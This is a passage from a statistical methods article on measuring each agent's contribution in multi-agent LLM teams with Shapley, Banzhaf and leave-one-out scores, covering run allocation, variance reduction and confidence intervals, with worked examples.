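where σ²_S is the coalition's single-run variance and a_i(S) is its weight in agent i's score. One more run of S lowers the sum by about A_Sσ²_S/r²_S. If this reduction were larger for one coalition than for another, moving a run to the first would help. At the best allocation the reduction is therefore equal for all coalitions, which means that

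$$r_S\propto\sigma_S\sqrt{A_S}$$

In a team of three, A_S is 1/3 for the full team and 1/6 for each coalition of one or two agents. The formula divides the example's 210 runs as follows.

| | P | C | T | PC | PT | CT | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unequal | 21 | 35 | 16 | 35 | 21 | 36 | 46 |

The unequal division reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by only about 10 per cent, from 210 to 189. For the planner and tester alone, dividing the runs among the four relevant coalitions in proportion to their standard deviations saves about 9 per cent of the runs.

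Larger teams gain much more, because their coalitions have very different weights. If all coalitions are equally noisy, the saving is 3 per cent for three agents, 28 per cent for five and 72 per cent for eight. With eight agents and 2,048 runs, the best division is approximately:

| Agents in the coalition | Number of such coalitions | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 109 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 41 |
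| 2 or 6 | 56 | 9 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 4 |
| 4 | 70 | 3 |

In the worst case for noise, this division lowers the half-width of each score from 0.096 to 0.051 without any extra runs. Developers who care only about the ranking can drop the full and empty coalitions, because errors in those two shift all the scores equally, and divide the runs among the other coalitions in the same proportions.

Dividing runs by coalition size has a precedent in methods that sample coalitions instead of running them all. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these methods. Maleki and colleagues' method calculates how many samples each size should get, while another gives every size the same number. These methods assume that a coalition always returns the same value, so they address a different source of error than run-to-run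 variation.

In practice σ_S is estimated from the pilot, and the estimate can be misleading. If the planner alone failed all ten pilot runs, the formula would give it no further runs. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each coalition's results avoids this by turning the planner's 0 out of 10 into 1 out of 12. Setting a minimum number of runs for every coalition is also sensible.

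Jia and Pei tested a related idea on data providers. Their method keeps the total sample size fixed and takes larger samples from providers whose records vary more. When the providers held different classes of handwritten digits, it reduced the variance of the estimated scores by 56.7 per cent relative to a baseline, slightly more than the 53.1 per cent for equal samples. In one setting on a dataset of wine ratings, however, the variance was more than twice as high as with equal samples. Their method measures the spread of the records themselves, which may be a poor measure of the noise in a coalition's value.

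### Reruns or new tasks and coalitions

Reruns compete with new tasks when the target is an average over tasks. If the developers can afford B runs in total, they can run m = B/r random tasks r times each. The variance of a success rate given earlier, σ²_B/m + σ²_W/(mr), then becomes

$$\frac{r\,\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}{B}$$

For a fixed budget of B runs, the variance of the estimated mean rises with r, the number of runs per task, so one run on each of B tasks is best. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. They add that once every available task is in use, only repeats can reduce the variance further.

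The same argument applies to coalitions when a team is too large to run them all. For games with random outcomes, Covert and Lee draw one coalition and one random outcome for each sample. Kolpaczki and colleagues measure how much computation a method uses by its number of coalition evaluations, since a single evaluation can refine the scores of several agents at once. With eight agents and 256 runs, developers would usually do better to run every coalition once than to run 51 of them five times. Any further runs must go to reruns or new tasks.

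#### When a new task costs more than a run

New tasks are rarely free. Someone has to write the task, prepare its environment and check the grader. Suppose this costs c_s for each task and each run costs c_r. A budget B then covers m = B/(c_s + r c_r) tasks, and the variance is

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{r}\right)(c_s+r\,c_r)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on r. One, rσ²_Bc_r, rises with r and the other, σ²_Wc_s/r, falls. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

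$$r^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}}$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and applies it to 16 models. Each model attempted 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, the variance within problems was 0.28 times the variance between them. At this ratio, the best number of runs per problem exceeds one only if adding a new problem requires more resources than about 3.5 runs. Five runs are best when a new problem requires the resources of about 88 runs.

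Using somewhat too many runs widens the interval only slightly. If a problem costs a tenth of that amount, five runs make the interval 9 per cent wider than the best number of runs would. Zhou and colleagues conclude that on this benchmark the main reason to repeat a problem is to measure the noise, for which two or three runs are enough.

The paper also calculates a limit on how much reruns can reduce the variance. Even unlimited reruns leave the variance between tasks, so the reduction is at most a factor of 1 + σ²_W/σ²_B, which equals 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. For the 14 models with consistent settings, this limit ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the typical confidence interval by only 14 per cent, and the most affected one by 23 per cent, because about 80 per cent of the problems gave the same result on all five runs.

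These ceilings may be too low for agent teams. The models wrote each solution in a single step, mostly at a low temperature of 0.3, so their runs had few chances to diverge. The intraclass correlation of 0.37 in the *AgentLens* data implies a ceiling of 2.7, enough to narrow an interval by about 40 per cent. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. On the hardest questions, the intraclass correlation was 0.304, which implies a ceiling of 3.3. GPT-5 reached 0.629 on the same questions. If a task costs as much as ten runs, the formula gives about four runs per task for the *AgentLens* agent, but fewer than two for the typical LeetCode model.

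This calculation changes in two ways for Shapley scores. First, every coalition can use the same task, so the developers pay to prepare it only once. With five agents, one round on a task takes 32 runs, so if preparing a task costs as much as ten runs, it costs less than a third as much as a round. Second, σ²_B must be the variance of the agent's score between tasks, because a task that is equally hard for every coalition doesn't affect the differences between them. If an agent is about equally useful on every task, that variance is small and reruns are nearly as good as new tasks. But preparing a task costs little compared with a round, which still favours new tasks in most cases.

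#### An experiment with two sources of error

Jia and Pei studied Shapley estimates whose error comes from both random data and sampled coalitions. The players were ten data providers, and a coalition's value was the accuracy of predictions made from its members' data. Each new draw of data for all the players produced a new realised game. For each game, Jia and Pei estimated the Shapley scores from a random sample of joining orders.

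Their results can be used to compare two ways of dividing 10,000 joining orders among games. Running 100 games with 100 orders each gave a lower variance than running ten games with 1,000 orders each, by 31 per cent on artificial data and 82 per cent on the wine ratings. This is because each new game adds both new data and new joining orders, whereas more orders in an existing game leave its data unchanged.

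Jia and Pei call the random data the dominant source of error. This fits the results on the wine ratings, where using ten times as many joining orders per game lowered the variance by only 41 per cent with 200 games. On the artificial data, the same change lowered it by 89 per cent, so most of the error there came from the joining orders. In teams of three to eight agents, running every coalition removes the error from joining orders, and the remaining noise comes from the runs and the choice of tasks.

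#### Variation that reruns cannot reach

Measurements can differ in more than their tasks and coalitions. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, the change in score between the original harness and a later version had a standard deviation of 11.92 points across 27 lineages. The smallest average gain the study could detect was about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Repeating every evaluation without limit would lower this only to about 5.9, assuming every harness had the run-to-run noise of 3.99 points that the study measured for one of them. If the noise were 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower it to about 2.1. Deciding whether repeats are worthwhile therefore requires measuring the run-to-run noise first.

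To measure how much automatic prompt rewrites help in general, developers likewise need several independent rewrites.

When the target is a single failed task, by contrast, only reruns can improve the estimate, because success on other tasks does not show the coalition values on this one. The developers in the example can detect the coder's lead over the planner with 80 per cent power in 40 runs, ten for each of the four relevant coalitions. They would need nearly 2,000 runs to detect the difference between the planner and the tester with the same power. Shah, whose method reruns a recorded failure from different steps, acknowledges the same trade-off between variance and budget.

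### What 100 tasks and three runs can resolve

Three runs on each of 100 tasks, the design that Lu and colleagues used, sounds generous. Whether it is enough depends on how far the repeats of a task agree. Suppose a team has five agents, every coalition succeeds half the time overall, and the errors of different coalitions are independent. With an intraclass correlation of ρ, the half-width of a score is

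$$h=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\,F_5}{100}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{3}\right)}$$

All 300 runs count as independent when ρ is 0, but the second and third runs of each task add no information when ρ is 1. The table also shows the half-width for the average over these 100 tasks alone, where only the noise within tasks matters.

| Intraclass correlation | Half-width, all tasks of this kind | Half-width, these 100 tasks |
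|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.30, GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| 0.37, *AgentLens* | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 0.78, Sonnet on Agents' Last Exam | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0 |

Greater consistency between reruns makes the result more precise for the tasks in the sample but less precise for tasks in general. A common mistake is to treat all 300 runs as independent in both cases. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs per problem in this way made the typical interval about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the existing ones. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were too close to separate.

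The half-width can fall outside the range from 0.026 to 0.045 when all the coalitions attempt the same tasks, because their errors are then no longer independent. If some tasks are hard for every coalition, that difficulty cancels out of the marginal contributions and the half-width shrinks. But if every coalition with the coder always passes the same half of the tasks, and no coalition passes anything else, the coder's score is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the others, and the half-width for tasks in general is 0.098. Developers can allow for both effects by calculating each agent's score on each task and using the spread of those 100 scores to calculate the half-width.

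Many of the effects that Lu and colleagues report are within these margins, including the median effects of removing an agent (0.026) and replacing its model (0.012). The margins assume worst-case noise, which overstates the uncertainty for some of their teams. At a success rate of 13 per cent, about the average for PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, they fall to 0.018 to 0.030, which is still wider than the median replacement effect. In a team of five, the margin for the difference between two agents' scores is 25 per cent larger than for a single score, or 0.033 to 0.057 at worst-case noise.

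With three runs per task and worst-case noise, reaching a half-width of 0.012 would take 475 to 1,423 tasks. Lu and colleagues spent an average of $228 per layout on the replacement coalitions for PlanCraft. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of tasks, that precision would cost about $1,100 to $3,200 per layout.

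## Getting more precision from the same number of runs

When more runs or tasks would cost too much, developers can try to get more information from each run. They can expose the coalitions they compare to some of the same random variation so that it cancels out, record more detail than pass or fail, fit a model to the coalition values, or choose a score that is less sensitive to noise. Some of these methods also change what the score means.

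### Pairing the coalitions

Suppose X and Y are the results of two coalitions, each with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If the coalitions attempt different tasks, ρ is 0. If they attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both results, and subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared effect.

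For example, suppose σ² is 0.25 and ρ is 0.37, the intraclass correlation in the *AgentLens* data. Two coalitions would have this correlation if every task were equally hard for both. The variance of the difference then falls from 0.50 to 0.315, so 63 paired runs give the same precision as 100 unpaired ones. Pairing helps even more if each task has several runs. With three runs on each of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.054 to 0.032, because the differences between tasks cancel and only the run-to-run noise remains.

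Shapley scores benefit in the same way. In any agent's score, the weights add up to 1 for coalitions with the agent and −1 for those without it, so an error that all coalitions share cancels. If all coalitions are equally noisy and any two have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of every score and every gap by 1 − ρ. But the coalitions on both sides of the comparison must share the error. A stored tester report that affects only the coalitions with the tester makes the tester's score less precise, as in the earlier calculation.

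Lu and colleagues used the same 100 tasks for every coalition, so their scores already have this advantage. A standard error calculated from the spread of the per-task scores accounts for it.

Pairing on tasks doesn't help with a single failed task, because the task never changes. The developers can instead pair on the environment by giving every coalition in a round the same starting files and stored search results, then using a new set for the next round. Using one set for all rounds might reduce the noise further, but the scores would then apply only to that set.

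Stored tool replies can also introduce bias. If they come from runs of the full team, the reduced teams are more likely to send requests that have no stored reply. Returning an error to such requests would lower the reduced teams' success rates and make the absent agents look more useful than they are. Sending them to the real tool instead avoids this bias, and the log should record how many each coalition sends.

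The possible gain from pairing also depends on the success rates. Two pass-or-fail results can be perfectly correlated only if they have the same success rate. In the three-agent example, the planner alone succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the tester alone 5 per cent, so the correlation between their results cannot exceed 0.69. If one coalition tends to succeed on the tasks where the other fails, ρ is negative and pairing makes the estimated difference noisier. Developers can estimate ρ from the pilot before relying on pairing.

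#### Why the same seed is rarely enough

Pairing runs by giving them the same random seed often has little effect with language models. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program uses one of them to choose each token. Suppose the coder works once with the planner and once without. The coder's two prompts differ, so the same random number can produce a different token. From then on the two texts also differ, and the program uses each later number to choose among different words.

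If all the agents draw from one sequence of random numbers, removing the planner gives the coder the numbers that the planner would have used. Giving each agent its own sequence solves that problem but doesn't stop the texts from diverging. With a hosted model, fixing the seed also doesn't remove rounding differences between server batches. A seed can therefore pair two runs only while the agents read exactly the same text. Saving that part of the run and copying it is more reliable.

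### Sharing the start of a run

Some coalitions behave identically at first. Suppose the tester starts work only after the coder finishes a draft. The developers can run the planner and coder up to that point, save the state, and continue from it twice, once with the tester and once without.

The saving depends on how much the draft determines the result. In this invented case, half the drafts are good and half are bad, and the averages match the success rates in the example:

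| | Good draft | Bad draft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| PCT | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Depending on the draft, one coalition's success rate is 0.30 above or below its average and the other's is 0.25 above or below, always in the same direction. The covariance with a shared draft is therefore 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 with separate drafts and 0.45 − 2 × 0.075 = 0.30 with a shared draft.

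Sharing also saves tokens. If the draft uses 60 per cent of a run's tokens, two continuations from one draft use as many tokens as 1.4 runs instead of 2. Together, the two effects reduce the tokens needed for a given precision by 53 per cent.

The largest savings come from teams whose agents never communicate. In the independent layout that Lu and colleagues tested, the system returns the first successful attempt, so a coalition succeeds if any of its members does. Developers can run each of five agents once and work out the results of all 32 coalitions from those five attempts. Running every coalition separately would take 80 attempts.

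The results of the 32 coalitions are then strongly correlated, because each agent's result affects all 16 coalitions that include it. Suppose each agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A batch of five attempts gives a Shapley score with a variance of 0.086, compared with 0.033 for a batch of 80. But averaging 16 of the smaller batches, which also takes 80 attempts, reduces the variance to 0.005, about a sixth of that for the single large batch.

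#### When sharing changes the question

Sharing leaves the expected scores unchanged only if the agents would have behaved the same way in both coalitions up to the saved point. If the coder's prompt says a tester will check the program, the coder may leave out checks it would otherwise write. Continuing that run without the tester measures how the team does when the tester disappears without warning, and a team designed to work without one could do better.

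Communication between agents limits how much of a run coalitions can share. In the decentralised layout, agents work in parallel for up to five rounds and exchange findings between rounds. An agent's first round can therefore be reused for every coalition that includes it, provided its prompt doesn't list the other members. Later rounds depend on which agents sent findings. In the centralised layout, the orchestrator assigns subtasks at the start, so runs with different workers may differ almost immediately.

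The number of different starting drafts also matters. If every continuation starts from the draft in the recorded failure, the results apply only to that draft. In the example, the tester adds 0.15 to a bad draft and 0.05 to a good one, and its marginal contribution when joining the planner and coder is the average, 0.10. Failed runs contain more bad drafts than usual, so using only drafts from failed runs would exaggerate how much the tester helps in general. Reusing the recorded draft is reasonable if the developers want to know whether the tester could have rescued that particular run, which is closer to the question Shah's method answers. For scores that apply to future runs, they need a fresh draft in each round.

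### Using graded scores instead of pass or fail

Under pass/fail scoring, a program that passes nine of ten hidden tests and one that passes none both count as failures. Scoring each run by the share of tests passed keeps this difference, so it can take fewer runs to detect an improvement.

Pass-or-fail grading can require many more runs than graded scores for the same precision. Suppose the quality of a run is normally distributed with the same spread in every coalition, and a run passes if its quality exceeds a fixed threshold. For small differences between coalitions, comparing pass rates takes 1.6 times as many runs as comparing average quality when about half the runs pass, 2.9 times as many when 10 per cent pass and 4.5 times as many when 5 per cent pass. Graded scores are therefore most useful for hard tasks, where most runs would fail.

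These figures are the best case because they assume that the grade measures exactly the quality that decides whether a run passes. In practice, a graded score defines a different coalition value and can give very different Shapley scores. Suppose a coder alone always passes nine of ten tests, a tester alone passes none, and together they always pass all ten.

| | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tests must pass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
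| Share of tests passed | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The team cannot complete the task without the tester, but the tester gets almost no credit under the graded score. If users need a working program, the first row is the right one, and more runs would not correct the second row.

Graded scores can also give an agent credit for turning clear failures into near misses. This credit may be useful information when a task is too hard for the whole team, but it is not evidence that the agent makes success more likely. If a language model assigns the grades, noise in its grading may offset some of the gain in precision.

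Developers can usually calculate both scores from the same runs. They can reasonably use the graded score to find large differences early and keep the pass rate as the main result. If the two scores rank the agents differently, developers should look at which tests each coalition fails before deciding which score fits their purpose.

### Fitting a model to the coalition values

Coalition values often follow a simple pattern. In the three-agent example, adding up fixed amounts of 0.125 for the planner, 0.500 for the coder and 0.075 for the tester predicts every coalition's success rate to within 0.10. *Regression adjustment* uses such a model to do most of the work and uses measurements to correct what it gets wrong. If f is the model's prediction for each coalition, the linearity of the Shapley formula gives

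$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

The first term can be calculated exactly from the model, so only the second, which depends on the model's errors, has to be estimated from a sample of coalitions.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents a version of regression adjustment that works with several kinds of model, including decision trees. Ordinary sampling of an agent's marginal contributions uses each result for only one or two agents. An earlier method uses every result for all agents, but its variance depends on the squared coalition values, which are usually much larger than the squared differences in value between neighbouring coalitions. Regression adjustment also uses every result for all agents, but its variance depends on the model's squared errors. In the three-agent example, the average squared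 coalition value is 0.167, while the additive model's average squared error is 0.0028, about 59 times smaller.

Training and correcting the model with the same results makes its errors look too small and can bias the estimate. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the results into ten parts. They train a model on nine parts, correct it with the tenth, repeat this for each part and average the ten estimates. With decision trees, using all the results for both steps typically made the error 1.8 times as large.

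Their main experiments scored the input features of predictions on eight datasets, with 12 to 101 features each. They measured *relative squared error*, the sum of the squared errors in the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores. With 40 coalition evaluations per feature, the average error was 0.000135 for the decision trees and 0.000457 for Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2024. Leverage SHAP fits an additive model and is more likely to sample coalitions that strongly influence the fit. When the regression-adjusted method uses an additive model and trains and corrects it on the same results, the two methods give identical Shapley scores.

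#### What noise does to the advantage

A trained prediction model always gives the same output for the same input, so the coalition values in those experiments had no run-to-run noise. When Witter and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the values, the decision-tree version was still the most accurate, often by several orders of magnitude, especially when the noise was small.

Results from teams of agents are usually noisy. In the three-agent example, the average single-run variance is 0.146. With one run per coalition, this noise raises the average squared error that the correction must deal with from 0.0028 to 0.148 with the model, and from 0.167 to 0.313 without it. The model's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of 59 to about 2.

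Noise affects Leverage SHAP for the same reason. Without noise, the method recovers the exact scores of an additive game from a small but sufficiently varied set of coalitions, but noise makes the measured values non-additive. With 30 runs of every coalition in the three-agent example, run-to-run noise alone gives a relative squared error of 0.028. This is about 60 times the average error of Leverage SHAP in the noise-free tests, so the difference between Leverage SHAP and the decision trees would be far too small to notice.

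Small teams have a more basic reason not to use these methods, which is that they may be able to evaluate every coalition. Eight agents can form 256 coalitions, and a budget of 40 evaluations per player gives them 320 evaluations. Witter and colleagues show that once every coalition is in the sample, their estimate matches the result of the ordinary Shapley formula, whatever model they use, so regression adjustment gives the same scores with the same noise.

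The method could still help if running every coalition is too expensive. Developers could, for example, use a language model's predictions of the coalition values as f and correct them with real runs. Whether this works depends on how accurate the predictions are. In the decentralised PlanCraft teams, the best judge's average squared error was 22 per cent of the error from guessing the average value for every coalition. In the centralised teams, even the best judge's error was about 13 times the error from guessing the average, so using its predictions as f would make the correction noisier.

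### Changing the weights

The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to every coalition size, so an agent's single marginal contribution to the group of all the others counts as much as all its contributions to pairs. The *Banzhaf score* instead weights every coalition equally:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

For the planner, this is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15)/4 = 0.125, the same as its Shapley score. Each agent has the same score under both formulas because no interaction in the example requires all three agents together.

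The scores differ if only the coder can write to the program file. The Banzhaf scores are then 0.0875 for the planner, 0.5625 for the coder and 0.0625 for the tester. They add up to 0.7125, but the full team succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so Banzhaf scores do not always divide a team's success rate exactly among its agents. Rescaling them would make them add up to 0.7 without changing their order, but they would no longer be average marginal contributions.

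In return, if two agents merge into one, the merged agent's Banzhaf score is the sum of their separate scores. Shapley scores lack this property. In the version where only the coder can write, the planner and coder have Banzhaf scores of 0.0875 and 0.5625, and the merged agent scores 0.65. Their Shapley scores add up to 0.642, but the merged agent's Shapley score is 0.65. This property of Banzhaf scores is useful when it is unclear whether two roles should count as one agent or two.

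#### The safety margin

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied which weights best protect a ranking from errors in the coalition values. Their players are training examples, and the value of a set is the accuracy of a model trained on it. They compared all *semivalues*, the scores that satisfy Shapley's conditions except possibly efficiency. These include Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores.

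Their analysis considers two players i and j, where i is clearly better. For every coalition size, replacing j with i raises the average value by at least τ. The *safety margin* is the smallest error that can reverse or erase the order of at least one such pair. Wang and Jia measure the error by squaring the change in every coalition value, adding the squares and taking the square root. They prove the following margins for n players:

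$$\text{leave-one-out: }\tau\qquad \text{Shapley: }\frac{\tau(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}}\qquad \text{Banzhaf: }\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$$

No semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. The smallest total error that can reverse a ranking changes the values of the coalitions with the largest weights the most. Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally, so none is especially vulnerable. The table gives the margins as multiples of τ.

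| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.41 | 8.00 |

The published margins are all too large by a factor of √2, because the proof counts only one of the two coalition values in each comparison. For example, lowering one value by τ/2 and raising the other by τ/2 erases a leave-one-out gap of τ, and this error has Euclidean norm τ/√2. The ratios between the three scores are still correct.

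The margin describes the worst case. An error of that size changes the order only if it falls on particular coalitions in particular directions, which random noise rarely does. Wang and Jia assumed the worst case because the noise is hard to analyse and because errors can also come from software bugs or deliberate attacks. Even for a regression with one variable, the noise distribution they derived has no workable formula for its probabilities. They acknowledge that the worst-case assumption may be too strong when the source of the noise is known. Developers who have run a pilot know roughly how noisy their coalitions' results are, so they can calculate the standard errors directly.

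If the noise differs between coalitions, equal weights may not be the best choice. *Weighted Banzhaf scores*, which Li and Yu proposed in 2023, include each of the other agents with probability p instead of one half. In Witter and colleagues' version of the formula, a coalition of k other agents gets the weight pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, so a lower p gives small coalitions more weight. In the three-agent example, the small coalitions that fail most of the time have little noise. With one run per coalition, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the variance of the planner's score from 0.073 to 0.053. The expected score also changes, from 0.125 to 0.115, because it now measures the planner's contribution when each of the other agents is usually missing.

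#### The experiment with 20 images

Wang and Jia tested the three scores on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after giving a tenth of the images wrong labels. They used 50,000 sampled sets for each type of score and trained a neural network on every set with five different random seeds. The resulting five versions of each score differed only because of randomness in the training.

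They then compared the rankings of 20 randomly selected images, five of them mislabelled, across the five versions. The average rank correlation was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next. Among all 2,000 images, fewer than 10 per cent of those at the top or bottom of these two rankings stayed there in every run.

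As Wang and Jia note, the difference comes partly from the weights and partly from how they estimated each score. For Shapley, they used random joining orders. A budget of 50,000 sets covers only about 25 orders of 2,000 images, so each image's score was an average of about 25 marginal contributions. For Banzhaf, they used every set to score every image, comparing the average accuracy of the roughly 25,000 sets that included the image with that of the roughly 25,000 that did not. If all the sets were equally noisy, the variance due to training noise would be about 1,000 times as large for the Shapley scores as for the Banzhaf scores.

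A stable ranking was not always more useful either. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf had the best overall results, but Shapley did better on four of the 13 datasets.

Unlike in this experiment, the developers of a five-agent team can run all 32 coalitions and use every result for every agent under both formulas. Each agent may change the success rate by several percentage points or more, while a single image among 2,000 barely affects accuracy. The two formulas' weights are also much more alike with five agents. The Banzhaf formula gives 1/16 of the weight to joining all four others, compared with 1/5 under Shapley. With 2,000 images, almost all the Banzhaf weight falls on sets of between 900 and 1,100 images, while Shapley spreads its weight evenly across all set sizes.

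### Three scores at the same budget

To compare the precision of the three scores fairly, suppose the developers have B runs in total and divide them evenly among the coalitions that each score needs. Shapley and Banzhaf need all 2ⁿ coalitions. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1, so each of them gets more runs. If every run has the same variance σ², the variance of an agent's score is:

- 4σ²/B for Banzhaf
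- 2ⁿFₙσ²/B for Shapley, where Fₙ is the factor calculated earlier for each team size
- 2(n + 1)σ²/B for leave-one-out

The table gives these variances as multiples of σ²/B.

| Agents | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.2 | 14 |
| 7 | 4 | 13.1 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 19.5 | 18 |

The variance of the Banzhaf score doesn't depend on the team size because the score is the difference between the average of B/2 runs with the agent and the average of B/2 runs without it. In a team of five, switching from Shapley to Banzhaf reduces the standard error by 23 per cent. This improvement is useful, but much smaller than the contrast between 0.038 and 0.856 in the image experiment.

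Leave-one-out gives more precise estimates than Shapley only with eight or more agents, and only because the runs are split evenly among coalitions. If the developers instead give more runs to the coalitions with larger weights, the figure for eight agents falls from 19.5 to 5.5 for Shapley and from 18 to 14.7 for leave-one-out.

In a team of five, leave-one-out takes 6 coalitions instead of the 32 needed for the Shapley score, but with the same number of runs per coalition, its variance is 9.4 times as high. Matching the Shapley score's precision would therefore take about 1.8 times as many runs in total. The increase in tokens would probably be even larger, since leave-one-out uses only the largest teams. This seems to conflict with the results of Lu and colleagues, who report that leave-one-out identifies the most important agents as effectively as methods that use many coalitions, at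 2.2 to 11.9 times lower cost. But they ran every configuration three times, whichever score they were calculating, so the saving comes from running fewer coalitions, and the scores were not compared at equal precision.

Both findings can be true. Removing the coder from the LiveCodeBench team lowered success by more than 0.6 in two layouts, an effect large enough that it can be detected even with imprecise scores. The extra variance matters when agents' scores differ by only a few percentage points, which makes the agents much harder to separate. Lu and colleagues also found that choosing which prompt to optimise took 79 per cent fewer tokens with leave-one-out than with Shapley, but again the comparison does not hold the precision of the scores equal.

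The scores differ in size, so even equal standard errors would not make them interchangeable. Suppose a team of five succeeds only if every agent is present. Each agent's leave-one-out score is then the full team's success rate, its Shapley score is a fifth of that, and its Banzhaf score is a sixteenth. Only the full team's results vary from run to run. If runs are split evenly among the teams each score requires, the full team gets 1/6 of them for leave-one-out and 1/32 for the other two scores. Relative to the square of the score, the variance of leave-one-out is therefore 5.3 times lower than that of the other two.

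The opposite happens when agents can replace each other. If either of two coders can always complete the task alone, both have a leave-one-out score of 0, however many times the team runs, while their Shapley and Banzhaf scores are 0.5 each. A developer deciding whether to remove one coder needs the leave-one-out scores, which correctly show that removing either one would make no difference. But two scores of 0 don't mean that the team can do without both coders.

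## Confidence intervals for scores and for rankings

Whichever score the developers choose, they need a range around it. A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true score in 95 per cent of repeated measurements. Suppose that five runs of every coalition in the three-agent example give these results:

| | P | C | T | PC | PT | CT | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in five runs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

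The empty coalition always fails, so its value stays at 0. The Shapley scores from this batch are 0.233 for the planner, 0.633 for the coder and 0.133 for the tester.

### Three procedures on one batch

The *plug-in interval* puts the observed success rates into the variance formula.

1. For each coalition, calculate p̂(1 − p̂)/(r − 1). Dividing by r − 1 instead of r makes the same correction as in the pilot.
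2. Multiply each result by the coalition's squared weight in the agent's score, and add up the products.
3. Take the square root to get the standard error, and go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

For the planner, the sum is 0.06/9 + (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.04)/36 = 0.0106, which gives a standard error of 0.103. The interval runs from 0.03 to 0.43.

The *bootstrap* treats the recorded data as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. Zhou and colleagues use a two-level version for models that attempt each problem several times. For Shapley scores it becomes:

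1. From the m tasks, draw m tasks with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every coalition.
2. For each drawn task and each coalition, draw r runs with replacement from the r recorded ones.
3. Average the drawn runs into coalition values and calculate the scores.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each score.

Using the same draw of tasks for all coalitions keeps their scores paired, because a hard task is then either included in every coalition's average or left out of all of them. For the same reason, step 2 should draw whole rounds if the coalitions in a round shared starting files.

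Step 2 counts some of the run-to-run noise twice, because the recorded success rates already contain it. In simulations based on their LeetCode data, Zhou and colleagues found that this widened the intervals by 0.3 to 4.8 per cent. Intervals for Shapley scores can widen much more, for example by 34 per cent when an agent's true score is the same on every task and each coalition has five runs per task. Skipping step 2 and keeping each drawn task's runs together avoids the double counting. With only one failed task, step 1 has nothing to draw from, so only the runs vary.

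The *Beta interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which here makes every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, and updates it with the results.

1. For a coalition with s successes in r runs, draw a success rate from the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + r − s). Draw independently for each coalition.
2. Calculate every agent's score from the drawn rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

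Applied to the batch, the three procedures give:

| | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.075 |
| True standard error | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.122 |
| Plug-in standard error | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.094 |
| Bootstrap standard error | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Beta standard deviation | 0.097 | 0.102 | 0.095 |
| Plug-in interval | 0.03 to 0.43 | 0.40 to 0.86 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
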